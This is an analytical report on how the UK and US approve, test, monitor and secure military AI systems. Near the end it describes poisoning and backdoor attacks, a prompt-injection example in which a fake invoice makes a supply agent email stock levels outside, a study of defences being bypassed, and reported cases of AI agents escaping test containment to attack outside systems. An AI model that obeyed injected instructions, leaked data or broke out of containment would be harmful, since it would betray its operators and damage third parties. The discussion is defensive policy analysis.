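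The ministry describes JSP 936 as in many ways an "ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools do not exist yet. The ministry promised to review it at least every two years, which made a review due in November 2026. The 2024 text still seems to be in force. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, more recent guidance known as the AIPH builds on JSP 936 and sets out the senior roles in more detail. If Taskforce RAID's exemptions from standard controls cover the committees that approve major risks, somebody will have to name another approver, possibly soon.

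### Senior review of autonomous weapons in the United States

The American scheme covers far fewer systems, and more senior officials decide whether to approve them. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version, sets out the rules. They would cover, for example, a US Army drone that searches a valley and attacks any tank of a certain model.

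1. **Classification.** The Army works out whether the drone needs senior review. It can ask a working group of officials for advice, and department rules should require it to document any claim that the drone is exempt.
2. **Approval before development.** The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve. They check the design and the plans. For example, the drone must be designed to stop or ask for instructions if it cannot finish an attack within the intended time and area, and there must be a plan for realistic tests.
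3. **Development and testing.** The Army builds the drone and tries it out.
4. **Approval before fielding.** The under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering, and the three officials now check results. The tests must have covered realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do. The Army must have shown that it can reprogram the drone quickly to correct bad behaviour, and lawyers must have finished their review.
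5. **Changes.** If the Army later makes a substantial change to the algorithms, the targets or the environment, the drone needs both approvals again.

The rule on changes would catch a move from desert to snow, as long as the Army admitted that the change was substantial.

*DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, called the 2012 version of this review "incredibly rigorous". It may be rigorous on paper, but in 2019, seven years after the Pentagon introduced it, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to go through it, according to Breaking Defense (2023), a trade publication. Either no proposed weapon had met the conditions for review or any that did had received waivers. In both cases, there was little experience of how the review worked in practice.

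On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, ordering the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI*. The deadline was 3 September, but no new text seems to have appeared publicly, so the 2023 version probably still applies.

### Systems that escape review

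The two schemes differ most in what they leave out.

| System | JSP 936 | Directive 3000.09 senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that drafts routine memos | Outside, if the risk from its output is low | Outside |
| Tool that recommends targets to an officer | Covered | Outside |
| Drone that attacks a tank column chosen by an operator | Covered | Outside |
| Drone that attacks any tank of a certain model | Covered | Covered |
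| Gun that shoots down missiles aimed at a crewed ship | Covered | Outside, if an operator supervises it |
| AI agent that attacks computer networks | Covered | Outside |

The American directive distinguishes the two drones by who selects the target. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a "specific target group", so a drone sent against it is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review. If the operator specifies only a model of tank, the drone itself finds and chooses which tanks to attack, so it counts as autonomous and needs the review. A drone that can work in both ways also needs the review, even if its owners expect to use the autonomous mode rarely.

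Some of the exemptions are reasonable. War on the Rocks defends the one for weapons that protect ships and bases, arguing that armed forces have used them for decades and the existing checks are good enough. These weapons also fire at incoming objects, and their operators usually know roughly what to expect.

The exemption for decision-support systems is much harder to defend. A semi-autonomous weapon can find possible targets, show them to an operator and rank them without senior review, as long as the operator makes the final selection. Software that only advises may not count as part of a weapon at all. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* quotes a Pentagon official's statement that the department's AI does "not autonomously select or strike targets", and describes a planned network of AI agents to support commanders in targeting. If the official's statement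 is accurate, a network that shapes thousands of strikes needs no senior review, while one small drone that selects a tank to attack on its own needs approval twice from three of the Pentagon's most senior people.

Decision-support systems are treated differently because a person stands between the software and the strike. In the case of the school in Iran, this reportedly gave no protection. A review of these systems would require someone senior to examine the evidence on how much protection human involvement gives before commanders relied on it.

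Systems that do not go through the senior review still face other checks. Semi-autonomous weapons need testing and a legal review. Software on a military network needs an authorisation to operate, in which an official formally accepts the security risk of running it. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, tools that write software with AI need a similar approval under rules that took effect in September 2026. But security approval, like the chatbots' clearance for sensitive data, is not evidence that a tool's answers are right.

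JSP 936 covers decision support, including logistics planning and proposing courses of action. It exempts common office tools where "the risk associated with the resulting material is low", so whether a tool is exempt depends on how people use it. An officer who pastes intelligence reports into an exempt office tool has probably brought it within the rules, but is unlikely to ask for a risk rating.

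### Waivers and the Barrier Removal Board

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review of an autonomous weapon in cases of "urgent military need", if one of the officials who would otherwise carry out the review requests it. The directive's general requirements for testing and a legal review still apply. Human Rights Watch (2023) calls the waiver a significant loophole. Some such power seems necessary, since a commander whose base faces a new kind of attack next week can't wait for two rounds of approval. But the directive does not define urgent need or set an expiry date for waivers, so a weapon fielded in an emergency could stay in service indefinitely.

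In January 2026, a memo on AI strategy from the Department of War (2026) introduced a broader waiver power. It required the under secretary for research and engineering to set up a "Barrier Removal Board", which meets monthly and may waive any non-statutory requirement. The board can also refer other obstacles to higher officials for an immediate decision. The memo's list of "blockers" that the department must eliminate includes test and evaluation, certification, authorisations to operate, contracting and hiring. In *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Lopez quotes Hegseth as saying that such barriers "are now treated as operational risks".

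Statutory requirements come from acts of Congress, while non-statutory ones are the department's own rules. The board cannot waive the law that bars major weapons programmes from full production until they complete operational testing. It also cannot abolish DOT&E, set aside the AI model assessment framework that Congress ordered in December 2025, or suspend the law of war.

These limits protect much less of the AI programme than they appear to. The law on operational testing covers only major acquisition programmes, the most expensive ones, and not a chatbot subscription or a cheap drone. Federal law requires agencies to secure their computer systems, but the department wrote many of the detailed steps for an authorisation to operate. Directive 3000.09 is also the department's own policy. Read literally, the January memo lets the board waive the senior review of an autonomous weapon, although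 the directive reserves that decision for the deputy secretary. It is unclear which rule would take precedence.

The board's position is also awkward. Emil Michael, the under secretary who set it up, is one of the three officials who must approve an autonomous weapon before development, and he oversees the standards for developmental testing. The Chief Digital and AI Office, which leads the adoption of AI, also reports to him. He is therefore responsible for speeding up AI adoption, for some of the checks on it and for removing checks that get in the way. A conscientious official might balance these duties well, but an assessor in his organisation who objects to a system is still opposing his main priority, which is to adopt AI faster.

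The memo does not require the board to publish its waivers or give reasons for them, so outsiders have little way of knowing how often it has used the power. The memo also calls for new commercial models to be in service within 30 days of their public release, leaving less than a month to assess each one.

A later memo on weapons that shoot down drones gives more detail on how approvals should work. Vincent (2026) reported in November, in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, that Hegseth had reissued it. According to *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's reprint of the department's announcement, every barrier to approval must have a named owner and a timeline. If an approver does not act within 30 days, the applicant notifies the secretary's office. Approvers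 should reuse earlier test data and may give temporary or conditional approval if tests suggest the risk is manageable.

Most of this is sensible. A named owner makes it less likely that an application will be left waiting, and a temporary approval has an end date, which the waiver in Directive 3000.09 lacks. Two parts are more worrying. An approver who refuses a request must give reasons and send them to a joint task force, but the announcement mentions no such duty for approvals, so it is easier for a busy official to approve than to refuse. The services also may not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. This saves pointless work on a gun, but if a supplier retrains its software every few weeks, somebody has to decide each time whether the change is material, which is hard to know without doing some of the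 review.

### Cuts to operational testing

DOT&E is the closest thing the United States has to an independent assessor of its weapons. In May 2025 Hegseth cut its staff by about half, to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. He argued that some of its functions were redundant and not required by law, and that cutting them would get weapons to troops faster. The department expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year. The department's budget request for fiscal 2027 would reduce the office's funding by two thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). A Senate bill would meanwhile give the office more autonomous weapons to check.

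The charge that DOT&E is redundant is partly right, because the armed services' own test agencies run most of the trials and DOT&E reviews their work. But the office exists to provide that second check, since the services' testers belong to the organisations that want the weapons. The department is therefore cutting the more independent of the two, and the saving is well under 0.1% of the defence budget. The stronger argument for the cuts is that the office's reviews delay weapons, but this depends on how often the delayed weapons turned out to be fine. The department would need to publish those cases to make the argument convincing.

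Under the plans for autonomous weapons, one body would also handle both testing and deployment. Project Agincourt, which Hegseth launched in September 2026, is meant to lead to a separate command for autonomous warfare. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* lists a joint task force as the body to watch for operational testing, training and deployment. The task force would then run trials that might rule out a weapon, even though its own success depends on getting weapons into use.

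### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft whose safety case had missed a fire hazard, caught fire shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, led an official review, published in 2009, which concluded that fuel had most probably overflowed during refuelling and reached a very hot pipe. The RAF had first fitted its Nimrods with refuelling equipment in 1982, in a hurry, for the Falklands War, and later made it permanent. The need in 1982 was real, but the change remained in place long after the emergency ended, which is also the danger with a waiver that never expires.

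The aircraft formally had every protection described in this section. Its manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared a safety case for the ministry's Nimrod project team, and the defence technology company QinetiQ served as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified, and had not made this clear to its customer. The project team accepted the work, and QinetiQ supported it at a key meeting without having read BAE Systems' reports.

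Haddon-Cave traced much of this to a belief that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for over 30 years. People who already believed this treated the safety case as paperwork. But a long record of flying without such a fire could not rule one out, and it was weakest as evidence about the newest equipment.

QinetiQ would pass a simple test of independence because it was a separate company, but it fails the more demanding tests because the project team had hired it, its role was unclear, and it could only advise. Access to the data didn't help either, because nobody read it. The head of the project team was responsible both for the aircraft's airworthiness and for meeting cost targets, at a time when the ministry's logistics organisation was trying to cut its costs by 20%. Haddon-Cave concluded that years of cuts and reorganisation had pushed safety down the list of priorities. Pressure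 to move quickly may affect officials in much the same way as pressure to save money.

Haddon-Cave recommended a new regulator, separate from the people who buy, fly and maintain the aircraft, and the ministry set up the Military Aviation Authority in 2010. The authority writes the safety rules for military flying, certifies aircraft and audits the organisations that operate them. Named officers, called duty holders, became personally accountable for risks to life. He also wanted shorter safety cases, written by people who knew the aircraft.

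Britain has no regulator for military AI equivalent to its military aviation regulator, which covers AI-enabled drones but not a targeting tool on a headquarters computer. JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's policy on AI, leaves most of the checking inside the organisation that wants the tool, roughly as it was for the Nimrod aircraft.

### Whether independent reviews spread the blame and cause delay

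Critics of independent reviews can also cite the Nimrod. BAE Systems, the project team and QinetiQ could each assume that another had checked properly. When several people have to approve a system, each may look less carefully, and after an accident each can blame the others. Suppose a reviewer who feels fully responsible catches a flaw 70% of the time. Three such reviewers would all miss it 3% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). But if each relies on the other two and catches it only 30% of the time, all three will miss it 34% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), slightly more often than the 30% for one careful reviewer.

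This is a good argument against panels that share a decision, including the three officials in Directive 3000.09 and the British committees. It is much weaker when one named person decides and a separate assessor advises, because their jobs differ and neither can leave the work to the other. In its January memo, the Pentagon asks for "single accountable leaders" for its main AI projects, which fits well with this arrangement, but it doesn't provide for anyone with the standing to tell those leaders that they are wrong.

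The other complaint is that reviews cause delay. If a weapon that stops drones is stuck in a review for six months, soldiers may die for lack of it, and their deaths won't appear in any accident report. The leaders of Project Agincourt also distrust paper approvals, as Haddon-Cave would have. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* reports their promise that systems "will not be declared ready on paper" and that competitions, exercises and combat will determine which ones survive.

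But trials with real units still miss rare faults, and a fault that first appears in combat may kill soldiers or civilians. Directive 3000.09 counts even a prototype as fielded once it is in operational use, so an autonomous weapon that needs the senior review should have it before being tried in combat. No weapon had been required to undergo the review by 2019, so it cannot have delayed one for long. It may have discouraged developers from proposing such weapons, which would not show up in any record. Confusion about the rules could have had the same effect, and clearer definitions would fix that without removing the review. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the definitions should be updated because people still cannot agree on what an autonomous weapon is.

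Much of the delay can be removed without reducing the assessor's independence. The counter-drone memo's 30-day limit would work just as well if the assessor had its own budget and a separate reporting line. After 30 days, the release authority could approve the system despite an unfinished or unfavourable assessment by signing a waiver, which would take an official who is confident in the system only a few minutes. The waiver would name the authority and have an end date.

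## Keeping a system safe after it enters service

A release authority approves a particular version of a system, for particular users and against a particular enemy. All of these change, so an approval becomes less reliable with age, even if it was correct when it was given.

The model changes whenever the supplier replaces it, and the users change too. GenAI.mil was optional at first, but in January 2026 the US Navy made it the mandatory generative AI platform for sensitive unclassified work and told its organisations to move to it by 30 April, according to Military Times' *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (2026). The work has also become more ambitious. Nine writers at the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used the platform to produce a complete operations order for an exercise in six weeks, a job that normally takes a much larger staff six to nine months.

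Enemies adapt as well. In Ukraine, Russian crews began welding metal sheds over their tanks to stop drones, and a detector trained on ordinary tanks may not recognise the modified ones. Attackers on computer networks also have new tools. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in November 2026 that there were indications that AI tools had enabled a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, according to CNA's *UK says AI trial found more than 1,300 security flaws*.

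Drift is a fall in a system's performance caused by changes in the world rather than in the software. The inputs may change, as with the tanks, or the right answer may change, as when the US Army rewrites a rule on waivers and its recruiting chatbot keeps citing the old one. The second kind of change is harder to notice because the questions look the same as they did during testing and the chatbot replies just as fluently.

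An approval should list the events that end it, such as a new model version, a new group of users or a new theatre of war. It also needs an expiry date, because drift may occur without any event that people would notice.

### Regression testing, rollback and withdrawal

Regression testing means repeating the tests a system passed before a change, to check that it still passes them. Testers have to compare the old and new versions question by question, because the average score can rise even when the new version makes mistakes the old one didn't. Suppose the old version of the recruiting chatbot answered 475 of 500 past questions correctly and the new one answers 480. The new version might have corrected 20 old mistakes and introduced 15 new ones. If all 15 concern medical waivers, recruiters who had learned to trust the chatbot on that subject could turn away more eligible applicants than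 before.

Rollback means restoring the previous version. It works only if the supplier still offers that version and the unit has kept its settings. Commercial suppliers regularly retire old models, so the contract has to guarantee access to the old one for some months after each update. Rollback also brings back the old version's faults, and it does not undo anything the new version has done. If an agent has deleted files, only a backup will recover them.

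Withdrawal means taking a system out of use without replacing it with another version, so the unit needs some other way to do the work. The Pentagon has already ordered one large withdrawal. During its dispute with Anthropic, it told personnel to remove the company's products from all national security systems. Vincent reports that a federal judge later called the set of actions that included this order "illegal and baseless". The reason for the order was contractual, not a safety failure, but in either case units can only remove a model if they know which of their tools contain it, including tools that other companies built on top of it.

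### What has to fit into 30 days

In its January memo, the Department of War told the CDAO to arrange a schedule with suppliers so the latest models could enter service within 30 days of public release. It made this a primary criterion for buying models and ordered monthly reports on how fast its main AI projects deploy.

Thirty days include about 21 working days, which have to cover at least three jobs: a security review, regression tests for each use, and notice to users of what has changed. According to a former official cited by Military Times, the Defense Information Systems Agency and the National Security Agency are both involved in security testing for GenAI.mil. If they finish in ten working days and users get five days' notice, six days are left for regression tests. Assuming that 100 uses depend on the model, each has 200 test questions, and a person takes five minutes to mark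 an answer, the marking would take about 1,670 hours, or six days' work for 35 people.

A department with three million personnel could manage that, but the testing would never stop. GenAI.mil has three suppliers, and if each released a new model every two months, a new round would begin every 20 days, before the previous one had finished. Testers could save time by starting during the security review, but realistic tests of sensitive work need sensitive questions, which nobody should give the model until the review is over.

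The marking estimate also covers only uses that testers can reduce to a list of questions. For others, a retest takes much longer.

| Use | What a retest needs | Possible in 30 days? |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about travel rules | A few hundred past questions with agreed answers | Yes |
| Summarising sensitive reports | Analysts who compare summaries with originals on a cleared network | Only if the security review is quick |
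| Helping a headquarters plan an operation | Exercises with the staff who will use it | Probably not |
| Changing settings on a military network | Long trials on a copy of the network, then a supervised period | No |
| Recognising targets | Trials in each climate and terrain | No |

The last two rows lie outside GenAI.mil, which Pentagon and OpenAI officials do not intend for combat. But the 30-day goal applies to the department's models in general, and officials are preparing frontier models for classified networks too.

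Rare failures make the problem worse. Testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure to show that failures happen less than once in 10,000 uses. If each trial is an hour-long planning exercise, that is a month's work for about 180 people.

The memo calls for a schedule that makes rapid deployment possible, but it does not require the platform to retire the old model or use the new one for everything. The platform could offer the new model for writing memos on day 30 and keep the old one for planning until the tests are done. It could also give the new model to 1% of users first. If half a million people each ask five questions a day, that 1% would ask 25,000. A model that made a serious error once in 1,000 answers, instead of once in 10,000, would make about 25 serious errors a day instead of two or three. If users reported even a third of them, managers would probably notice the problem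 within days, while 99% of users were still on the old model.

### How the Pentagon has done so far

The Pentagon took much longer than 30 days to add its second supplier. It announced in February 2026 that ChatGPT would join GenAI.mil. Kelley and Konkel (2026) reported the expected date on 16 June in *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’*. ChatGPT launched on 31 August, about eight weeks after that date and more than six months after the announcement. Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, attributes the launch to "months of security testing".

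Adding a supplier involves contracts and a new hosting environment, which the department does not have to repeat for each model, so this is an imperfect test of the goal. Updates from a supplier already on the platform may well be much faster. The department doesn't seem to have published how long those updates take, or how many regressions its testers have found. But if security testing alone takes months, either the department will miss its goal or somebody will shorten the tests. The memo's incentives favour shorter tests, because a supplier that asks for another month to fix a fault does worse on a primary buying criterion.

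### The case for fast updates

Delay also causes harm. If half a million users get 250 serious errors a day in total and a new model would halve that number, waiting 30 days leads to 3,750 avoidable errors. Old models also have flaws that attackers have had time to study, and that the supplier has often already fixed in newer models. The memo says the department cannot work with models that are "months or years old", and that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning models whose behaviour does not fully match what their users intend.

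Cyber defence is the best example of why models should be kept up to date. CNA reports that the British government used AI tools to search the systems of 18 departments, found more than 1,300 vulnerabilities and fixed all the critical ones. An attacker with similar tools could have found many of the same vulnerabilities, and might have found them first if the government had been using last year's model.

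The argument is strong for security fixes and for work that someone checks anyway. It is weaker for everything else, because it depends on the new model being better at the unit's own work, which nobody knows until the regression tests are run. A model that does better on public benchmarks may still do worse at reading an old supply database. Suppliers can also release security fixes separately from new models. They can often correct a dangerous flaw with a small patch or a filter that blocks certain requests, which a unit can test faster than a whole new model.

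### What monitoring needs

Monitoring starts with an inventory of the systems in use that records each one's model version, purpose, owner and last test. Without it, nobody knows whom to warn when a fault is found. Thomas (2026), in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*, reports that a freedom of information request revealed this gap at the ministry in November 2026, and that the ministry leaves individual staff to verify what the AI has written.

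The finding concerns policy documents and is not evidence that the ministry has lost track of its targeting tools. Thousands of people follow these documents, and if a model were found to invent legal references, the ministry could not quickly find the policies that contained them. A searchable line naming the model and what it was used for would take a few seconds to add to each document, though it would not make sense to register every paragraph that a chatbot has tidied up. The UK Ministry of Defence wrote in its 2022 AI strategy that there was "no single overall owner for AI in Defence". Its Responsible AI Senior Officers could now keep an inventory for each organisation, but somebody would have to combine them.

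Logs record the request, the answer, the model version and any action that followed. The Pentagon already requires something similar for software. According to GitLab's *AIが書いたコードを「未検証」として扱う 米国戦争省指令8430.01*, Instruction 8430.01, in force since 8 September 2026, requires teams to record which model and version they used to write or test code, and with which data. GitLab sells software that keeps such records, so it benefits if the requirement sounds demanding. The same requirement would suit operational plans and target lists just as well. Logs also create a security risk, because a record of everything a headquarters has asked an AI would be valuable to a spy.

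A unit should decide in advance how many logged errors will lead it to suspend a tool, because once people depend on a tool they can usually find a reason to excuse a bad week. Suppose a unit checks a random sample of 200 answers a week from a tool that normally gets 2% of them wrong, and suspends the tool if it finds ten or more errors. It would suspend a tool that was working normally about once every two and a half years. If the error rate rose to 6%, the unit would have about a three in four chance of noticing within a week. If the rate rose only to 4%, the unit would take between three and four weeks to notice on average, so detecting a slow rise requires a larger sample or a comparison over several months. For the worst failures, such as proposing a strike on a hospital, one case should be enough to suspend the tool.

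JSP 936, the British policy, does not specify who must then act on the number. Each system needs a named person, with a deputy for nights and leave, who can switch it off without asking permission. A senior officer who meets the project team once a month is the wrong choice. The named person also needs milder options, because soldiers in battle may be in more danger without the tool than with it. Limiting the tool to certain targets or requiring a second check may be enough.

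### Reporting incidents and near misses

Logs and samples miss failures that look like normal operation. Users often notice these first, so they need a way to report them. An incident is an event in which a system causes harm or acts outside its intended limits, and a near miss is one in which harm is narrowly avoided. An analyst who spots a school on a list of proposed targets has seen a near miss. Near misses matter because they reveal the same weaknesses as accidents before anyone has died.

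Aviation has the best model for this kind of reporting, partly because of a crash in December 1974. The crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood how low they could safely fly on their approach to Washington and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but it had no regular way to warn TWA's.

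In response, the United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in the mid-1970s. Pilots send their reports to NASA, which cannot punish them and removes their names. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for accidental violations that a pilot reports within ten days. These protections do not cover crimes or deliberate violations. NASA puts the reports into a shared database that any airline can search.

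Aviation also separates safety inquiries from decisions about blame. Under international rules, accident investigators work only to prevent future accidents, while courts and employers decide separately who was at fault. After serious crashes, the US Air Force similarly uses a safety board, which can promise witnesses confidentiality, and a separate board to collect evidence that lawyers and commanders may use. The armed forces could therefore adapt existing procedures for AI.

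Aviation's practice of reporting near misses would need some changes to work for military AI. A clerk who gets a wrong answer usually just retypes the question, and is less likely to remember the error than a pilot who nearly hits a mountain. The tool should therefore have a button that saves the request, the answer and the model version, so that a report takes seconds. Even then, the number of reports would not measure how often a system fails, because users cannot report errors they do not notice. A unit that starts sending more reports may only have become more careful, so its commander should not count the increase against it.

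Secrecy is the hardest part of reporting faults. If a report says that a detector misses vehicles with a certain paint pattern, an enemy who obtained it could use that pattern to hide vehicles. The full report therefore has to stay on a classified network, while every unit with the detector gets a short warning that says what to do, such as having a person check all images from a certain area, without explaining why. A small team also needs clearance to read reports from every programme, including the most secret ones. Otherwise one secret programme could find a fault in a model while another went on using it, as TWA did with the approach to Washington. The team should also be able to recreate the fault with harmless examples, because the supplier needs to know about it too.

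Officials can use secrecy to hide embarrassing failures. American classification rules have long forbidden this, but a programme that classifies its own failures cannot be relied on to enforce the ban. Someone outside the programme should review these classification decisions and publish at least the number of serious incidents. Users who report incidents through the proper channel must not be punished for including secret details. A Senate bill would create a repository for AI incidents, but without these protections it might receive few reports.

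### Widening an agent's permissions step by step

AI agents make all of this more urgent, because an agent can act before anyone reads a log. The US Army's cyber command has responded by giving its agents very little freedom at first and adding more as they prove themselves. Its method has four steps:

1. Task Force Lexington, a team of about ten people, trains each agent for one human job, such as data engineer, and has it practise in a sandbox, an isolated environment where mistakes can't reach real systems.
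2. The agent has to earn a job qualification, to standards comparable with those for people, before it gets a mission, according to TechRadar's *US Army gives AI agents cyber jobs*.
3. The agent works on the Army's part of the military network. MeriTalk (2026) reports that staff check its work daily and retrain it after mistakes.
4. A governance board inside the command decides whether the agent may do a task unsupervised, as Ceder (2026), in *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*, reports.

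So far a human remains in the loop for all the agents' work. SC Media's *Army establishes new task force to explore AI in cyber command* reports that 17 groups of agents scan the network every day and that none may accept risk on its own. The command deliberately avoided commercial frontier models, so it has none to replace under the 30-day goal. That probably helps, since training the agents to reproduce human workflows took about 45 days.

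Working up from small permissions is a sound method, but the commander, Eubank, has not said publicly what evidence the board requires. He said none of the agents "have strayed to this point" and credited the command's "tight framework", according to The Vanguard USA. That is encouraging, but an agent with few permissions has few chances to stray, so its good record is much weaker evidence of what it would do with more freedom than of how it handles its current tasks. Even for the same task, 1,000 checked attempts without a serious error only show that the error rate is probably below about 0.3%, so an agent that did the task 1,000 times a day could still make about three serious errors a day.

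Retraining complicates the record further, because it changes the system and some of the agent's earlier record no longer applies. The board should count only the work done since the last retraining, plus a regression test on older tasks. The job qualification is also less reliable for an agent than for a soldier. An exam for soldiers can leave out a great deal, because anyone who passes it can be expected to know not to shut down a hospital's network to stop a virus. An agent might pass the same exam and still shut the network down.

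The record's reliability also depends on how well staff check it. The command could measure this by planting known errors in the agents' work and counting how many the staff catch. Staff may still be unable to keep up with the agents. Eubank said an agent could do in two days what took an analytics support officer six months, or about 125 working days. If checking takes a tenth of the officer's time, each two-day job needs more than 12 days of checking, so one agent would keep about six people busy. Staff will have to check samples, and the board should know how large the samples were.

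The amount of evidence required should depend on how much damage a mistake could do and whether anyone can reverse it. An agent that only reads network records needs less evidence than one that may disconnect a laptop, which needs less than one that may shut down a server or attack someone else's network. The Army will soon have to apply this principle to Project Griffin, which is meant to produce agents that respond to intruders within limits set by human operators. An official said the Army's existing monitoring platform detects malicious activity with a success rate of about 90%, which was good enough while people decided what to do about each alert. Before an agent starts disconnecting people, the board also needs to know how often the platform mistakes a legitimate user for an intruder.

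There is a good argument for accepting less evidence in cyber defence. Lt. Gen. Jeth Rey, another senior Army officer, said adversaries already operate at machine speed while the Army still defends its network at human speed. If an intruder can copy a database in minutes, an agent that waits an hour for approval is nearly useless. This justifies giving an agent early permission for quick actions that staff can reverse, such as cutting off one account for ten minutes while someone looks at it, but not for wiping a server or attacking another network.

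When an agent gets a new model, is retrained or has a serious near miss, its permissions should automatically drop by at least one level until it requalifies.

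## Security against attack and dependence on suppliers

Retesting and monitoring mostly catch faults that arise by accident, but an enemy will look for faults that these checks miss. Some attacks exploit the way AI models learn and follow instructions, so ordinary computer security, such as passwords and encryption, only partly prevents them. A military also depends on the companies that make its models. These companies can change a product, withdraw it or refuse to sell it for certain uses.

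### Poisoned data, deceptive inputs and stolen models

Poisoning means planting examples in a model's training data so that it learns a fault. The most useful fault for an attacker is a backdoor, which leaves the model working normally until a certain word or image appears. In October 2025 researchers from Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 poisoned documents were enough to make a language model produce gibberish whenever a chosen phrase appeared. About the same number worked on models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training, also called its weights), although the larger model had trained on more than 20 times as much text. Gibberish is a mild fault, and the researchers did not show that the result holds for larger models or worse behaviour. Still, it suggests that an attacker may not need to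 control a fixed percentage of the training data.

The usual defence against poisoned data is to record where each item came from, limit who can change it and inspect a sample. If 250 of the six million detections in Ukraine's drone data were poisoned, a team that inspected 10,000 at random would have about a one in three chance of seeing at least one poisoned detection, and would still have to recognise it. With a commercial language model, a ministry usually can't do even this, because the supplier keeps the training data.

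An enemy can also attack a model by changing its inputs, without tampering with its training. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, describes a test in which eight Marines tried to approach a robot trained for six days to detect people walking. Two of them somersaulted, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed up as a fir tree. The robot detected none of the eight, though a human sentry would almost certainly have noticed the moving box.

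Developers can train a detector on tricks like these and add a heat sensor so that the enemy has to fool two instruments at once. But training on known tricks does little against new ones. Deception also works on people, which is why armies have long built dummy tanks, but a trick that fools one copy of an AI detector will usually fool every other copy. An enemy who has stolen the model can also practise on it in private.

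Theft of the weights is therefore a threat in itself. A thief can search the model for weak points, remove its refusals by further training and perhaps recover secret data that it learned from. Defenders keep few copies, encrypt them and limit how fast data can leave the building. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up a terabyte, so a limit of one megabyte a second would stretch the theft to nearly 12 days, long enough for someone to notice. At that rate, a 50-megabyte detection model could be copied out in under a minute. If the model is on a drone, the enemy may not need a network, because some drones crash on the enemy's side of the front line. Encryption offers less protection on a drone, since the drone has to decrypt the model to use it. A commander should probably assume that the enemy will obtain any model carried on a drone.

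### Hostile instructions and inferred secrets

A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text, and it can mistake one for the other. In an attack called prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a document that the model will read. For example, if an agent sorts a supply depot's email and can look up stock levels, an attacker could send a fake invoice containing instructions to email those levels to an outside address. In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed a similar flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. A single email could make the assistant leak internal data without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft has fixed the flaw.

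Developers train models to ignore such instructions and add filters to catch them. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere attacked 12 published defences, adapting their methods to each, and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. The designers of most of these defences had reported that attacks almost never succeeded, but they had mainly tested against fixed lists of known attacks. A hostile intelligence service would also try new ones.

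It is safer to assume that some attacks will succeed and to restrict what the agent can do. If an agent that reads outside mail has no access to secrets, or no way to send anything out, an attacker who manipulates it gains little. Each restriction also makes the agent less useful, because the depot wanted it to read messages and act on them. GenAI.mil has hundreds of thousands of agents, so the platform itself would have to block the dangerous combination of permissions.

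An enemy may also learn a secret that no document contains, such as the hypothetical system's prediction of which units would struggle over the next 60 days. Such leaks predate chatbots. In 2018, a map of exercise routes published by the fitness app Strava revealed the outlines of military bases. Language models make such inferences much easier. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab et al., 2023) found that GPT-4 could infer personal details such as location and income from ordinary Reddit posts with up to 85% accuracy. Newer models are probably better at it.

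To stop an AI system from revealing secrets by combining data, operators can limit which data it may combine and check how sensitive its answers are. Neither defence works very well. A set of 1,000 documents contains about 500,000 possible pairs and 166 million groups of three, so nobody can review every combination in advance. A filter on the answers needs a list of what is secret, and attackers could target that list.

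US policy is meanwhile making more data available to combine. The January 2026 memo on AI strategy lets the Chief Digital and AI Office order the release of any department data to cleared users with a valid purpose, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*. Officials who refuse must justify their refusal within seven days. Wider access may well make AI more useful, but officials have only a week to make the difficult case that a dataset harmless on its own would be revealing when combined with others.

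### Agents that attack outside systems

In 2026 agents from leading developers broke into outside systems without authorisation. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 OpenAI agents in a supposedly isolated cyber test had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured security tests. Because these were tests of hacking ability, they are weak evidence of how often an office agent would do anything similar. They are much better evidence that containment can fail, since the barriers were set up by developers who knew their own models better than any customer could.

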